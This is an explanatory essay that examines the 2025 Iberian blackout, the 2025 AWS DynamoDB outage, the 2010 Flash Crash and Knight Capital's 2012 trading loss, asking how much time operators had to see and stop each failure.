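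In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, reducing the flow between the two countries and reconnecting lines. This stopped the swings but left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose, according to *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the panel that investigated for ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators. Low voltage during the swings had also forced operators to disconnect some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

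By 12:32, the swings had subsided and voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts (kV), the usual European limit for a 400 kV network. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and the panel's briefing give the rest of the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise; large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation |
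| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces start to disconnect, with 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

The second of the three large losses of generation came 19 seconds after the first, and the third came one second after that. Automatic systems disconnected customers as intended, but their designers had prepared mainly for a shortage of generation, not for a rapid rise in voltage.

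Control room operators could see voltages and flows on the main network, but pv magazine reports that they had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying. The local distribution companies also had no production data from units below one megawatt, most of them rooftop solar panels. A transmission operator sees only a town's demand minus the town's solar output. This net demand rose by about 317 megawatts across Spain in the last minute before the large disconnections. Power Magazine attributes part of the rise to rooftop panels switching off automatically, but people turning on appliances would have produced the same reading.

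Even the voltage readings could be misleading. When the Granada transformer disconnected because of overvoltage, the voltage at its connection to the main network was 417.9 kV, which was within the limit, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) explains that fast changes on the 400 kV side raised the voltage too far on the 220 kV side, where protective equipment then disconnected generators. Transformers can correct such a difference, but typically only after a delay of 10 to 60 seconds.

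The time the operators had depends on when the count starts. At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and according to the briefing, the rest was not connected because of the time manual switching required. From then, the operators had 57 seconds before the Granada transformer disconnected and 76 before the Badajoz plants did. If switching alone would have taken longer than this, the final voltage rise was too fast to stop by hand. If the operators could have switched the reactors in time but needed the minute to decide, the rise was opaque in real time.

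The window was much longer if counted from when the grid became vulnerable. A generator in Andalusia that should have helped control the voltage became unavailable the evening before. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, carried out security assessments in the morning and decided it did not need a replacement. EPRI reports that this left fewer large generators controlling the voltage than on any other day recorded in 2025. Six days earlier, the voltage in the south-west had risen by about 20 kV in less than two minutes.

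On the morning of the blackout, operators also carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions. Control rooms usually have programs that check the effects of such changes every five or ten minutes, but EPRI warns that rapid switching can outpace them. An operator might make several changes before seeing a proper assessment of the first.

Two electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and both have an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator's decisions. The operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), has the opposite interest. It maintains that its calculations assumed all generators would meet their legal duties, and that some did not absorb the required reactive power. Both accounts may be right, because an operator who assumes that generators are complying, and has no display that shows otherwise, can make a reasonable decision that leaves the grid short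 of voltage control.

This failure fits Perrow's description much better than the 2003 blackout did. The investigating panel found no single cause, and a measure that damped the oscillations made the voltage problem worse. The failure also suggests that grids belong closer to the complex end of his chart than he placed them. But his critics can cite the panel's simulations, in which larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and its view that the remedies were already technically feasible. The panel also found similar root causes in a 2024 grid failure in south-east Europe, so there had been an earlier warning from elsewhere, as there was before Three Mile Island.

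According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel began work on 12 May 2025, published a factual account on 3 October and gave its findings on causes on 20 March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout. Its 49 members met 16 times. They had to gather records from many companies, and missing data delayed them. Some owners of generating plants had no fault records, so the panel never established why certain units disconnected. In its own earlier review, Red Eléctrica also lacked the information to assess how customers had been disconnected inside the distribution networks.

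The main sequence of the blackout could therefore be traced, but not every detail. Complete records are especially hard to collect from small solar installations. EPRI reports that after a blackout in Sri Lanka in February 2025, the grid's owner went door to door to collect logs from thousands of solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid.

The Spanish overvoltage did not last long enough before the collapse to count as a voltage violation under the formal categories for grid incidents. According to an extract from the panel's report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage was more than 10 percent above its reference value for 16 seconds. A violation has to last more than 30 seconds.

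### A deleted list of addresses

A company can own an entire system and keep detailed records, yet still have to discover during a failure how the system's parts interact. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, had such a failure in its Northern Virginia region in October 2025. AWS's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* is the only detailed account of what happened inside the system.

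DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. To reach it, they look up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), which works like a telephone directory. One program writes plans for updating DynamoDB's DNS entries, and three copies of another program carry out the plans independently, so the updates continue if one copy fails.

Shortly before midnight on 19 October, one of these copies was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan to DynamoDB's main entry, another copy had installed a much newer one. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The faster copy then began its routine clean-up of old plans and deleted the one now in use. This removed every address for the entry and left the system in a state the automation could not repair.

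It was a race condition, like the fault in the Ohio alarm program. Several independent copies were supposed to make the system more resilient, but they also made this interaction possible.

Services began failing at 11:48 pm. Engineers traced the trouble to DynamoDB's DNS entries by 12:38 am and had restored them by 2:25. But the program that manages AWS's physical servers had not been able to renew its connections with many of them. When it tried to renew them all, the attempts took so long that they timed out and rejoined the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and tried several remedies before limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines running the program. The program had renewed all its connections by 5:28.

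This created a backlog in another program, which sets up network connections for new virtual machines. Some of these machines went into service before their connections were ready. As a result, equipment that was working properly failed its automatic health checks, and the system kept removing it from service and putting it back. AWS's monitoring detected this at 6:52, almost four and a half hours after engineers had repaired the original fault. They stopped the automatic removals at 9:36.

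## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Amazon owned the system its engineers were repairing, but the US stock market of 2010 had no single owner. Hundreds of firms traded the same shares on competing exchanges, while futures on those shares traded on a separate exchange in Chicago, under a different regulator. On the afternoon of 6 May, prices across these markets fell by more than 5 percent in about five minutes and then recovered almost as fast.

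Nearly all of this trading was electronic, so it left records, and two regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, had the power to demand them. Their staff released preliminary findings on 18 May and a full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

Investors began the day fearing that Greece would not pay its debts, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 2.5 percent. Unfilled orders to buy the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion, according to the summary of the full report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

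At 2:32, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed for 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had run a similar sale before, using human traders along with programs that considered price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours in that sale, but about 20 minutes in this one.

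Sellers use volume targets to avoid swamping a market, on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts around. Suppose that other business comes to *B* contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading, counting the sale itself and any reselling that follows. If *V*ₖ is the total volume in minute *k*, then

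*V*ₖ₊₁ = *B* + 0.09 *m* *V*ₖ.

Let *B* be 10,000. If nobody resells, *m* is 1, volume settles at about 11,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells about 990 of them. If *m* is 10, volume settles at 100,000 a minute and the program sells 9,000. Once *m* exceeds about 11, both keep growing even without new buyers. The real market was messier, but the staff found that the program sold faster as volume rose, even though buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

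High-frequency firms were among the first to buy, building up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually hold. From 2:41 through 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of them. Arbitrageurs were also buying, and their trades spread the fall to the share market. If the future traded at 1,120 and the matching shares at 1,125, an arbitrageur could buy the future, sell the shares and keep the difference, but selling the shares would push their price down. In those four minutes, the E-mini and SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index, both fell by about 3 percent.

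By 2:45:13, few outsiders were still buying. Over the next 14 seconds, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly trading with one another. The price fell another 1.7 percent in roughly 15 seconds, about nine times as fast as in the four minutes before. The remaining buy orders then totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, about as many as the fund company's program had been selling every 23 seconds.

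| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini and SPY each fall about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls another 1.7 percent, to its low of 1,056 |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic rule pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes; the price steadies and soon rises |
| 2:45:29 to 2:47:59 | Each of the 30 Dow shares reaches its low |
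| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the remaining 40,000 after it, so it made more than half of its sales while prices were recovering.

In the share market, the worst price falls came after the futures had stopped falling. Many firms' trading programs had shut off automatically, and brokers that normally filled small investors' orders themselves were sending those orders to the exchanges instead. Stop-loss orders became market orders when almost nobody was buying. Procter & Gamble fell 36 percent from its 2:40 price, reaching its low at 2:47:15, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

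A few shares and funds traded at stub quotes. The preliminary findings list 11,510 trades at prices at least 90 percent below those of 2:40, covering about 3.55 million shares sold for an average of 16 cents. Some buyers paid as much as $100,000 for a share. But over 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade in which a security sold for 60 percent or more above or below its 2:40 price. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, about 70 percent of which were exchange-traded funds.

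### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 p.m., a program called stop logic paused trading in E-mini futures without any human decision. CME, the exchange that runs the E-mini, uses the program to halt trading briefly when a trade would set off stop-loss orders that would push the price outside a set range. For the E-mini, the range was six points either way, or about 0.6 percent at that afternoon's low.

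The halt lasted five seconds, which is a long time for a trading program but barely enough for a person to read a headline. During the halt, traders could still add and cancel orders, but none could execute, so new bids could collect without sellers immediately using them up.

In slides presented later that month, SEC and CFTC staff (2010) dated the start of the rebound to the pause. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in all markets, although it had an interest in promoting a mechanism it already used. The timing fits, but the E-mini had just become very cheap, and buyers might have returned at 2:45:33 even without the pause.

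The share market had no common pause that afternoon and kept falling for another two and a half minutes. This suggests that the pause in futures trading worked, but does not prove it, because the share market also had problems that the futures market did not, such as stub quotes and competing exchanges with different rules. According to the preliminary findings, stop logic had also halted the E-mini several times in similar conditions during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008. The program could act each time without information about why the orders had disappeared.

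### What people could see at the time

The fund company knew the most about its own sale. Reuters identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager, which would not confirm this but said it had been selling E-minis that day. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* quotes the firm's account that its managers thought Europe's crisis might spread to the United States and decided to reduce their exposure quickly.

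By 2:44, anyone watching the sale could see that the price had dropped sharply. They could also have known that the program ignored prices, because the firm had chosen the program. Stopping it would have been easy, and a price limit would have stopped it automatically, so this part of the event looks more like a poor choice of tool than real-time opacity. But the managers were selling because they feared a crash, so falling prices could mean either that their program was selling too fast or that the crash had begun. In the second case, stopping would have left the funds unprotected.

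Other traders could see the selling but not who was doing it or why. At about 2:45, the systems of many firms that normally quoted share prices stopped automatically because prices had moved too far. These stops are meant to give people time to think. According to the full report, staff at these firms had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, how much their firm had already lost, whether it was near its risk limits, and whether its computers could cope with the volume. Some feared a "cataclysmic event" they had not yet heard about, because so many kinds of security were falling at once.

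They also had to guess which trades the exchanges would cancel. Suppose a share cost $40 at 2:40, and a market maker bought 1,000 at $15 and sold them a minute later at $20. She seemed to have made $5,000. That evening, the exchanges would cancel the purchase, because $15 was more than 60 percent below $40, but not the sale. She would then owe 1,000 shares and have to buy them at about $40, losing about $20,000. Nobody could do this calculation at 2:46, because the exchanges had not yet chosen the 60 percent threshold.

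Traders also had reason to doubt the data. In a 2012 order, the SEC found that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had been sending quotes to some paying customers before it sent them to the public feed. During busy periods in the first half of 2010, the gap was sometimes several seconds. The E-mini fell so fast just before the pause that a price five seconds old would have been wrong by more than half a percent. A trader who saw different prices on two feeds could not easily tell a delay from a fault. The staff did not think delays were the main cause of the crash, but found that uncertainty about data affected what traders did.

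Many firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and a significant number stopped trading altogether. Some switched to trading by hand but could follow only a few securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

Withdrawing was sensible for a single firm because it would prevent further losses whether the cause was bad data, a broken program or a war. The firm did not need a diagnosis to protect itself, so in that sense the event was not opaque to it in real time. For the market, however, the right action did depend on the cause. If the prices came from a temporary shortage of buyers, firms needed to stay and buy. They would have had to establish this between about 2:45 and 2:47, when most of the damage to shares occurred, but nobody could learn soon enough that the withdrawal of so many firms was making the crash worse. According to the full report, buyers and sellers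 returned only as firms found time to check their data and systems. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00.

The exchanges had a similar problem. When a share's price moved too quickly, NYSE slowed its trading to let more orders arrive, while other exchanges traded as usual. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange where most exchange-traded funds were listed. A rule called self-help allowed this when another exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond. Both rules were reasonable for the exchange using them. The staff reported in their preliminary findings that some people thought NYSE's slowdown had rebuilt liquidity, while others thought it had driven orders to exchanges with even fewer buyers.

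Regulators could see the least. They had the same public prices as everyone else but had to ask brokers who had made the trades.

Some researchers think a better gauge would have warned people. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that trading in the E-mini had become increasingly one-sided in the hours and days before the crash, which makes market makers likely to lose money and leave. Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into *n* blocks of equal volume *V* and estimates how many contracts in each block came from eager buyers and how many from eager sellers:

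VPIN = (1/*n*) Σ |buysᵢ − sellsᵢ| / *V*.

A block of 1,000 contracts with 550 buys and 450 sells scores 0.1, while one with 200 buys and 800 sells scores 0.6. If a high average score reliably came before trouble, an operator could have acted on it without knowing about any particular seller.

Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko found in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014) that VPIN peaked after the crash, and that most of its apparent predictive power came from a mechanical link with trading volume. These findings are a serious problem for VPIN, but they do not rule out a better measure. Such a measure would have to give warning before a crash and also avoid false alarms on the many volatile afternoons when no crash follows.

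### Tracing twenty minutes of trading

The staff had to collect records of more than 19 billion traded shares. They also had the best bid and ask on each exchange for over 7,800 securities, for every millisecond of the day. A trading day has 23.4 million milliseconds, so a single exchange with a quote for every security would have about 180 billion bid-ask pairs. By the time of the preliminary findings, the CFTC alone had received over 25 gigabytes of data in more than 307,000 files, and it expected more.

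Matching the records was harder than storing them. Each exchange had its own rules about what to record, what to call it and how to arrange the file. Exchange records identified the broker but not the customer, and two brokers might know the same customer by different names. The staff also interviewed traders, because the files did not show why the traders had acted as they did.

The preliminary findings came out 12 days after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, 2010). They ran to 151 pages (Euromoney, *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash*, 2010) but offered only hypotheses about the cause. The staff had found no evidence of hacking, terrorism or a typing error, but could not completely rule them out. When Schapiro (2010) testified to the Senate two days later, the SEC still did not know why the crash had happened, but it was already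 working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares. The full report, CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, mainly describes 20 minutes of that day and came out 147 days after the crash.

On 11 May, five days after the crash, the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, told Congress about a trader who had only sold between about 2:32 and 2:51 p.m. and had accounted for about 9 percent of the volume in that time. He also said that this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before, and the preliminary findings repeated his account. Regulators needed several more months to decide how much the sale had mattered.

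### One set of records, several explanations

When the full report appeared, Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit" and, a few lines later, "now that we know what happened" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). The two remarks are compatible, because people can know what happened and still disagree about which parts mattered. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, interpreted the report as tracing the crash to a single sale. According to WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain*, most attendees at a trading conference soon afterwards doubted that explanation and blamed almost everyone else in the business.

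CME objected as well, calling the sale a legitimate hedge in a response quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010). It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume of 5.7 million, and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was running. It also argued that market sentiment had been clear well before the sale.

Those percentages are accurate, but total volume is a poor basis for comparison when high-frequency firms are trading the same contracts back and forth. The staff also made a narrower count, limited to traders who were building up or reducing positions for longer than a few minutes. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold over 80,000 contracts net, while the buyers bought about 50,000. The fund company's 35,000 contracts made up as much as 44 percent of that selling. Without them, and with everything else unchanged, the group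 would have bought more than it sold.

However, without the fund company's sale, every other trader would have seen different prices from 2:32 onwards, and the recorded orders do not show what those traders would have done at those prices. An investigator can replay one program from its rules and records, but to rerun the whole afternoon without the sale, she would need the rules of every firm's program, and human traders have no such rules to copy. Even a perfect log of 6 May would therefore not settle whether the sale caused the crash.

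Several claims of this kind can also be true together. Perhaps the crash required both the sale and the withdrawal of market makers. In that case, part of the dispute is about which necessary condition to call the cause, and more data would not resolve that part.

Andrei Kirilenko, a former chief economist of the CFTC, and three colleagues used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the accounts on both sides, to compare how high-frequency firms traded during the crash and on the three previous days. They found that the firms' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. The researchers took this as evidence that these firms did not trigger the crash, but an earlier version of their paper concluded that the firms' response to the heavy selling had made the crash worse. Both conclusions can hold, because a trading rule that does no harm when there are plenty of buyers can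 do a lot of harm once they have left. In a summary for the LSE, the researchers compared the crash with the sudden swing in the market for US government bonds in October 2014 and called for mechanisms to stop such events. In a staff report, the SEC (2020) similarly said that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some kinds may make unusual stress worse.

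Others disputed how the sale had worked. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund company's program had mostly placed orders above the best bid and waited for buyers. If so, other sellers used up more of the waiting bids than the program did. Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), emphasized arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY. They found that it broke down during the crash, which cut sellers in Chicago off from buyers in New York.

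In April 2015, the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before they are filled. A large false offer to sell makes the market look weak, and the spoofer can profit when others lower their prices. According to the CFTC, on 6 May Sarao's program kept sell orders worth between $170 million and $200 million just above the market price. These orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all waiting sell orders in the E-mini, and the program changed them more than 19,000 times. The CFTC said this had contributed to the conditions behind the crash.

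The full 2010 report had not mentioned him, perhaps partly because a spoofer's most important orders never trade. Even a complete record of trades omits them, and someone studying a record of orders has to think to look for large ones that keep moving. According to Liam Vaughan's book *Flash Crash* (2020), a private trader noticed the pattern while studying data from that day and told the authorities.

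It is unclear how much Sarao contributed to the crash. By the CFTC's own account, he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. Its effects may have lasted longer, since traders who had lowered their bids might not have raised them at once. But in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the original explanation, a large and badly executed sale in a weak market. Their simulation showed that such a sale could cause a crash without any spoofing, but it did not rule out that spoofing contributed to this one.

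Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement in 2020. The plea does not settle the question either, because spoofing is a crime whether or not the market crashes.

Few people dispute the main sequence of trades, so the crash was traceable to that extent. Disagreement about how to weigh the causes has continued for years after investigators obtained the records.

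### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail as a remedy for scattered records. This single database records every order for US shares and listed options from when a broker receives it until it trades or the customer cancels it. Each customer has one identifying code, whichever brokers they use. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012, but brokers did not begin reporting to the database until 2020.

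The SEC first proposed that firms report most of this information in real time. After objections about cost and difficulty, it set the deadline in the final rule at 8:00 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day. Firms then have until the third trading day to correct errors, and regulators receive the corrected and linked records on the fifth.

If the trail had existed in 2010, the first reports about the crash would have been due at 8:00 a.m. on Friday 7 May, more than 17 hours after the futures market paused and too late to help anyone who had to act at 2:45 p.m. The corrected records would have arrived on 13 May, five days before the staff published their preliminary findings. The staff could have spent those first days analyzing the data instead of collecting files and matching names.

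The trail would also have lacked the orders that mattered most at the start, those from the fund company's sale and from Sarao. They were for E-mini futures, which the CFTC regulates, and the trail covers only shares and options.

Clock differences also limit what investigators can learn from the trail. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two brokers' clocks can differ by up to 100 milliseconds. If one broker's record shows an order 30 milliseconds before another's, an investigator cannot be sure from the timestamps which came first. Exchanges must keep far more accurate clocks, which helps establish the sequence of trades but not the sequence of decisions inside firms.

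If live reports had included futures on 6 May, a regulator could have checked at 2:40 p.m. which accounts had sold the most in the previous ten minutes, and the fund company would have been near the top. But the list would not have shown why the company was selling, and similar sales had ended without a crash. The regulator would have had about five minutes to decide whether to interrupt a legal hedge on a day when many investors had good reason to sell.

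The audit trail's future became less certain in 2025. In February, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers, after complaints that the database endangered investors' privacy. Each customer still has a code, so investigators can follow one person across several brokers, but they must ask a broker who that person is. In July, a federal appeals court overturned the SEC's 2023 order dividing the trail's costs between exchanges and brokers. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had also called for a review of the whole system.

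The trail can still help operators indirectly. Regulators who use it to trace one crash may learn which warning signs to look for and where to set automatic limits before the next one. But only regulators can search the whole database. A trading firm whose program starts to malfunction has to rely on its own logs, the public price feeds and whatever the exchange tells it by phone.

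## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of Knight Capital's programs sent millions of unwanted orders to the US stock market for about 45 minutes, and its operators could not find the cause in time. Knight, a market maker that accounted for about 10 percent of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million. It owned all the code involved, and the fault could be explained in a few sentences once someone had found it. So the delay in finding it can't be blamed on divided ownership, as in the Flash Crash, or on an intricate fault.

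The fullest public account is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the agency's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### An old function and a reused flag

The program was a router called SMARS. Other parts of Knight's system passed it customer orders, known as parent orders, and it sent one or more smaller child orders to exchanges and other trading venues. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, it might send ten child orders for 100 shares each. The system had to count the shares bought so far, or it would keep buying after the customer had all 1,000.

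SMARS had a function called Power Peg, which included such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, its engineers moved the count to an earlier point in SMARS so that another application could use it. After that, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg, and nobody noticed the problem because nobody was using the function.

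The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to start a program on 1 August 2012 to attract orders from small investors. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. Some orders would carry a flag, a yes-or-no marker that tells the router how to treat them, and the engineers reused the flag that had once started Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe as long as the new code replaced the old code on every server. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but one of them missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

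An order with the flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) adds that an installation script failed silently, but the SEC found only that a technician had not copied the code.

The leftover code had done no harm for nine years, even though its count had been missing for the last seven. Power Peg would have stayed dormant if the engineers had chosen a new flag or the technician had updated all eight servers. If Power Peg had still had its count, the eighth server would have stopped each order when it was complete.

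### From 212 orders to 4 million executions

After the market opened at 9:30 a.m., SMARS sent millions of child orders for 212 customer orders. The child orders led to over 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. On average, each customer order produced about 19,000 executions, and Knight made nearly 1,500 trades a second. The SEC (2013) press release refers to more than 4 million orders rather than executions. The two numbers can differ because an order can lead to several executions or none.

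Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer orders were complete, but it did not send this information to SMARS. *Developer Operations and Engineering Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) suggests that the root cause may have been that the router kept issuing orders without rechecking whether they served the trading system's goals. The count that Knight moved in 2005 was a simple check of this kind, so the suggestion overlaps with the SEC's explanation.

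By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. Its own trading had moved many of the prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 percent.

Knight appears to have lost the money when it sold the shares whose prices it had driven up, according to *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012). WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* reports that the firm later put its trading losses at $457.6 million and the total cost at $461.1 million.

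Knight could not undo most of the trades. Under the clearer cancellation rules regulators had set after the Flash Crash, the NYSE cancelled trades in only six of the 140 securities it reviewed, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*. Five days after the fault, a group of investors rescued Knight with $400 million and took most of the company in return.

### What the staff saw

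The first signs appeared at about 8:01 a.m., when SMARS was already processing some orders for early trading. An internal system began sending emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, a group of employees had received 97 of them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

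*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the emails "automated alerts", which makes the staff look more careless than they do in the SEC's account. An alert is meant to interrupt someone, but these emails were more like log entries. Their wording might also have misled a reader, because Knight had retired Power Peg years earlier, so "disabled" could sound reassuring. Still, anyone who wondered why Power Peg was mentioned at all had almost 90 minutes to find out before the losses began.

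At 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up on PMON, the firm's main tool for monitoring risk. PMON showed positions only after trades had happened. It had no link to order entry, so it could not stop orders, and it gave no automatic warnings. It did not display the limits on each account, so the person watching had to know them. PMON also fell behind and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy, and trading was very heavy that morning.

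The NYSE's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, said that the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening, as Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. A Wall Street Journal article quoted on Slashdot put the call at about 9:35. It said that Knight's traders and supervisors had difficulty locating the problem in their systems, and that the exchange had to call several times.

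### How a total can hide a fault

In a net total, Knight's final positions almost cancel out, as the holdings of programs P and Q did on the screen that read zero. If *v*ᵢ is the value of the position in stock *i*, positive for shares the firm owns and negative for a short position, then

net position = Σ *v*ᵢ = $3.5 billion − $3.15 billion = $0.35 billion

gross position = Σ |*v*ᵢ| = $3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion.

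The net position was about 5 percent of the gross position. A net total is still useful for estimating the effect of a market-wide move. If all 154 stocks had fallen by 5 percent, Knight would have lost $175 million on the shares it owned and gained $157.5 million on its short positions, for a net loss of $17.5 million.

But Knight's buying tended to push prices up, and its selling tended to push them down. When prices returned to normal, Knight would lose money on both groups of stocks. If the shares it owned fell 5 percent and those it had sold short rose 5 percent, it would lose $332.5 million. Its actual loss of $460 million was larger than its net position.

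This illustration uses the final figures, and the SEC did not find that anyone at Knight was watching a net total. The positions were building up in the "33 Account", which temporarily held several types of positions, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer order. Staff could see that the account was growing, but because it combined positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

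Knight had set a gross limit of $2 million for the 33 Account but had not connected the limit to any automatic control. The gross position grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, fast enough to pass the limit in less than a second. Even at a tenth of that rate, an automatic limit would have taken effect within about eight seconds, without anyone needing to know that Power Peg existed.

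### The repair that spread the fault

While trading continued, Knight's technology staff tried to find the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. That left the old code on those servers, so new orders with the flag started Power Peg on all eight servers instead of one.

This was a reasonable thing to try. Engineers often return to the last working version when trouble starts just after an update, as Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) points out. If the new code had been faulty, removing it would have helped. The actual fault was that one server lacked the new code, which called for the opposite repair:

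| | If the new code is faulty | If one server lacks the new code |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the new code | Stops the fault | Spreads it to the other seven servers |
| Copy the new code to the eighth server | Spreads it to the eighth server | Stops the fault |
| Disconnect SMARS | Stops the unwanted orders | Stops the unwanted orders |

The staff could have told the two explanations apart by grouping the child orders by server, because at first only the eighth server was malfunctioning. But to try this, they would have had to suspect SMARS already. According to Bloomberg News, they looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause.

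Disconnecting SMARS would have worked under either explanation, but to choose it, the staff needed to know that the orders were coming from there.

### Where the 45 minutes went

A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. How long the intervention window was depends on how much loss counts as the harm to prevent:

| Loss to avoid | Window after 9:30 at the average rate |
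|---|---|
| $7.5 million, roughly what an earlier error had cost Knight in October 2011 | 44 seconds |
| $100 million | Almost 10 minutes |
| $289 million, Knight's revenue in the second quarter of 2012 | About 28 minutes |

The early windows were probably longer than this, because the unwanted trading seems to have built up gradually. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that total NYSE volume was 12 percent above its recent average in the first minute and 116 percent above it in the third. It peaked at 9:58, at about six times the average. The failed repair might explain some of this increase, but the SEC does not say when the staff removed the code.

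If the harm is defined as a loss of $100 million, Knight had about ten minutes to prevent it. Detection took at most half of that time, since PMON showed large positions at the opening and the exchange called at about 9:35. It is less clear how long stopping SMARS would have taken. Traders at other firms said they could normally halt a program with a single command, while the SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned. But staff who removed software from seven servers during the fault could presumably also have shut those servers down. Most of the time therefore went on diagnosing the fault and deciding what to do.

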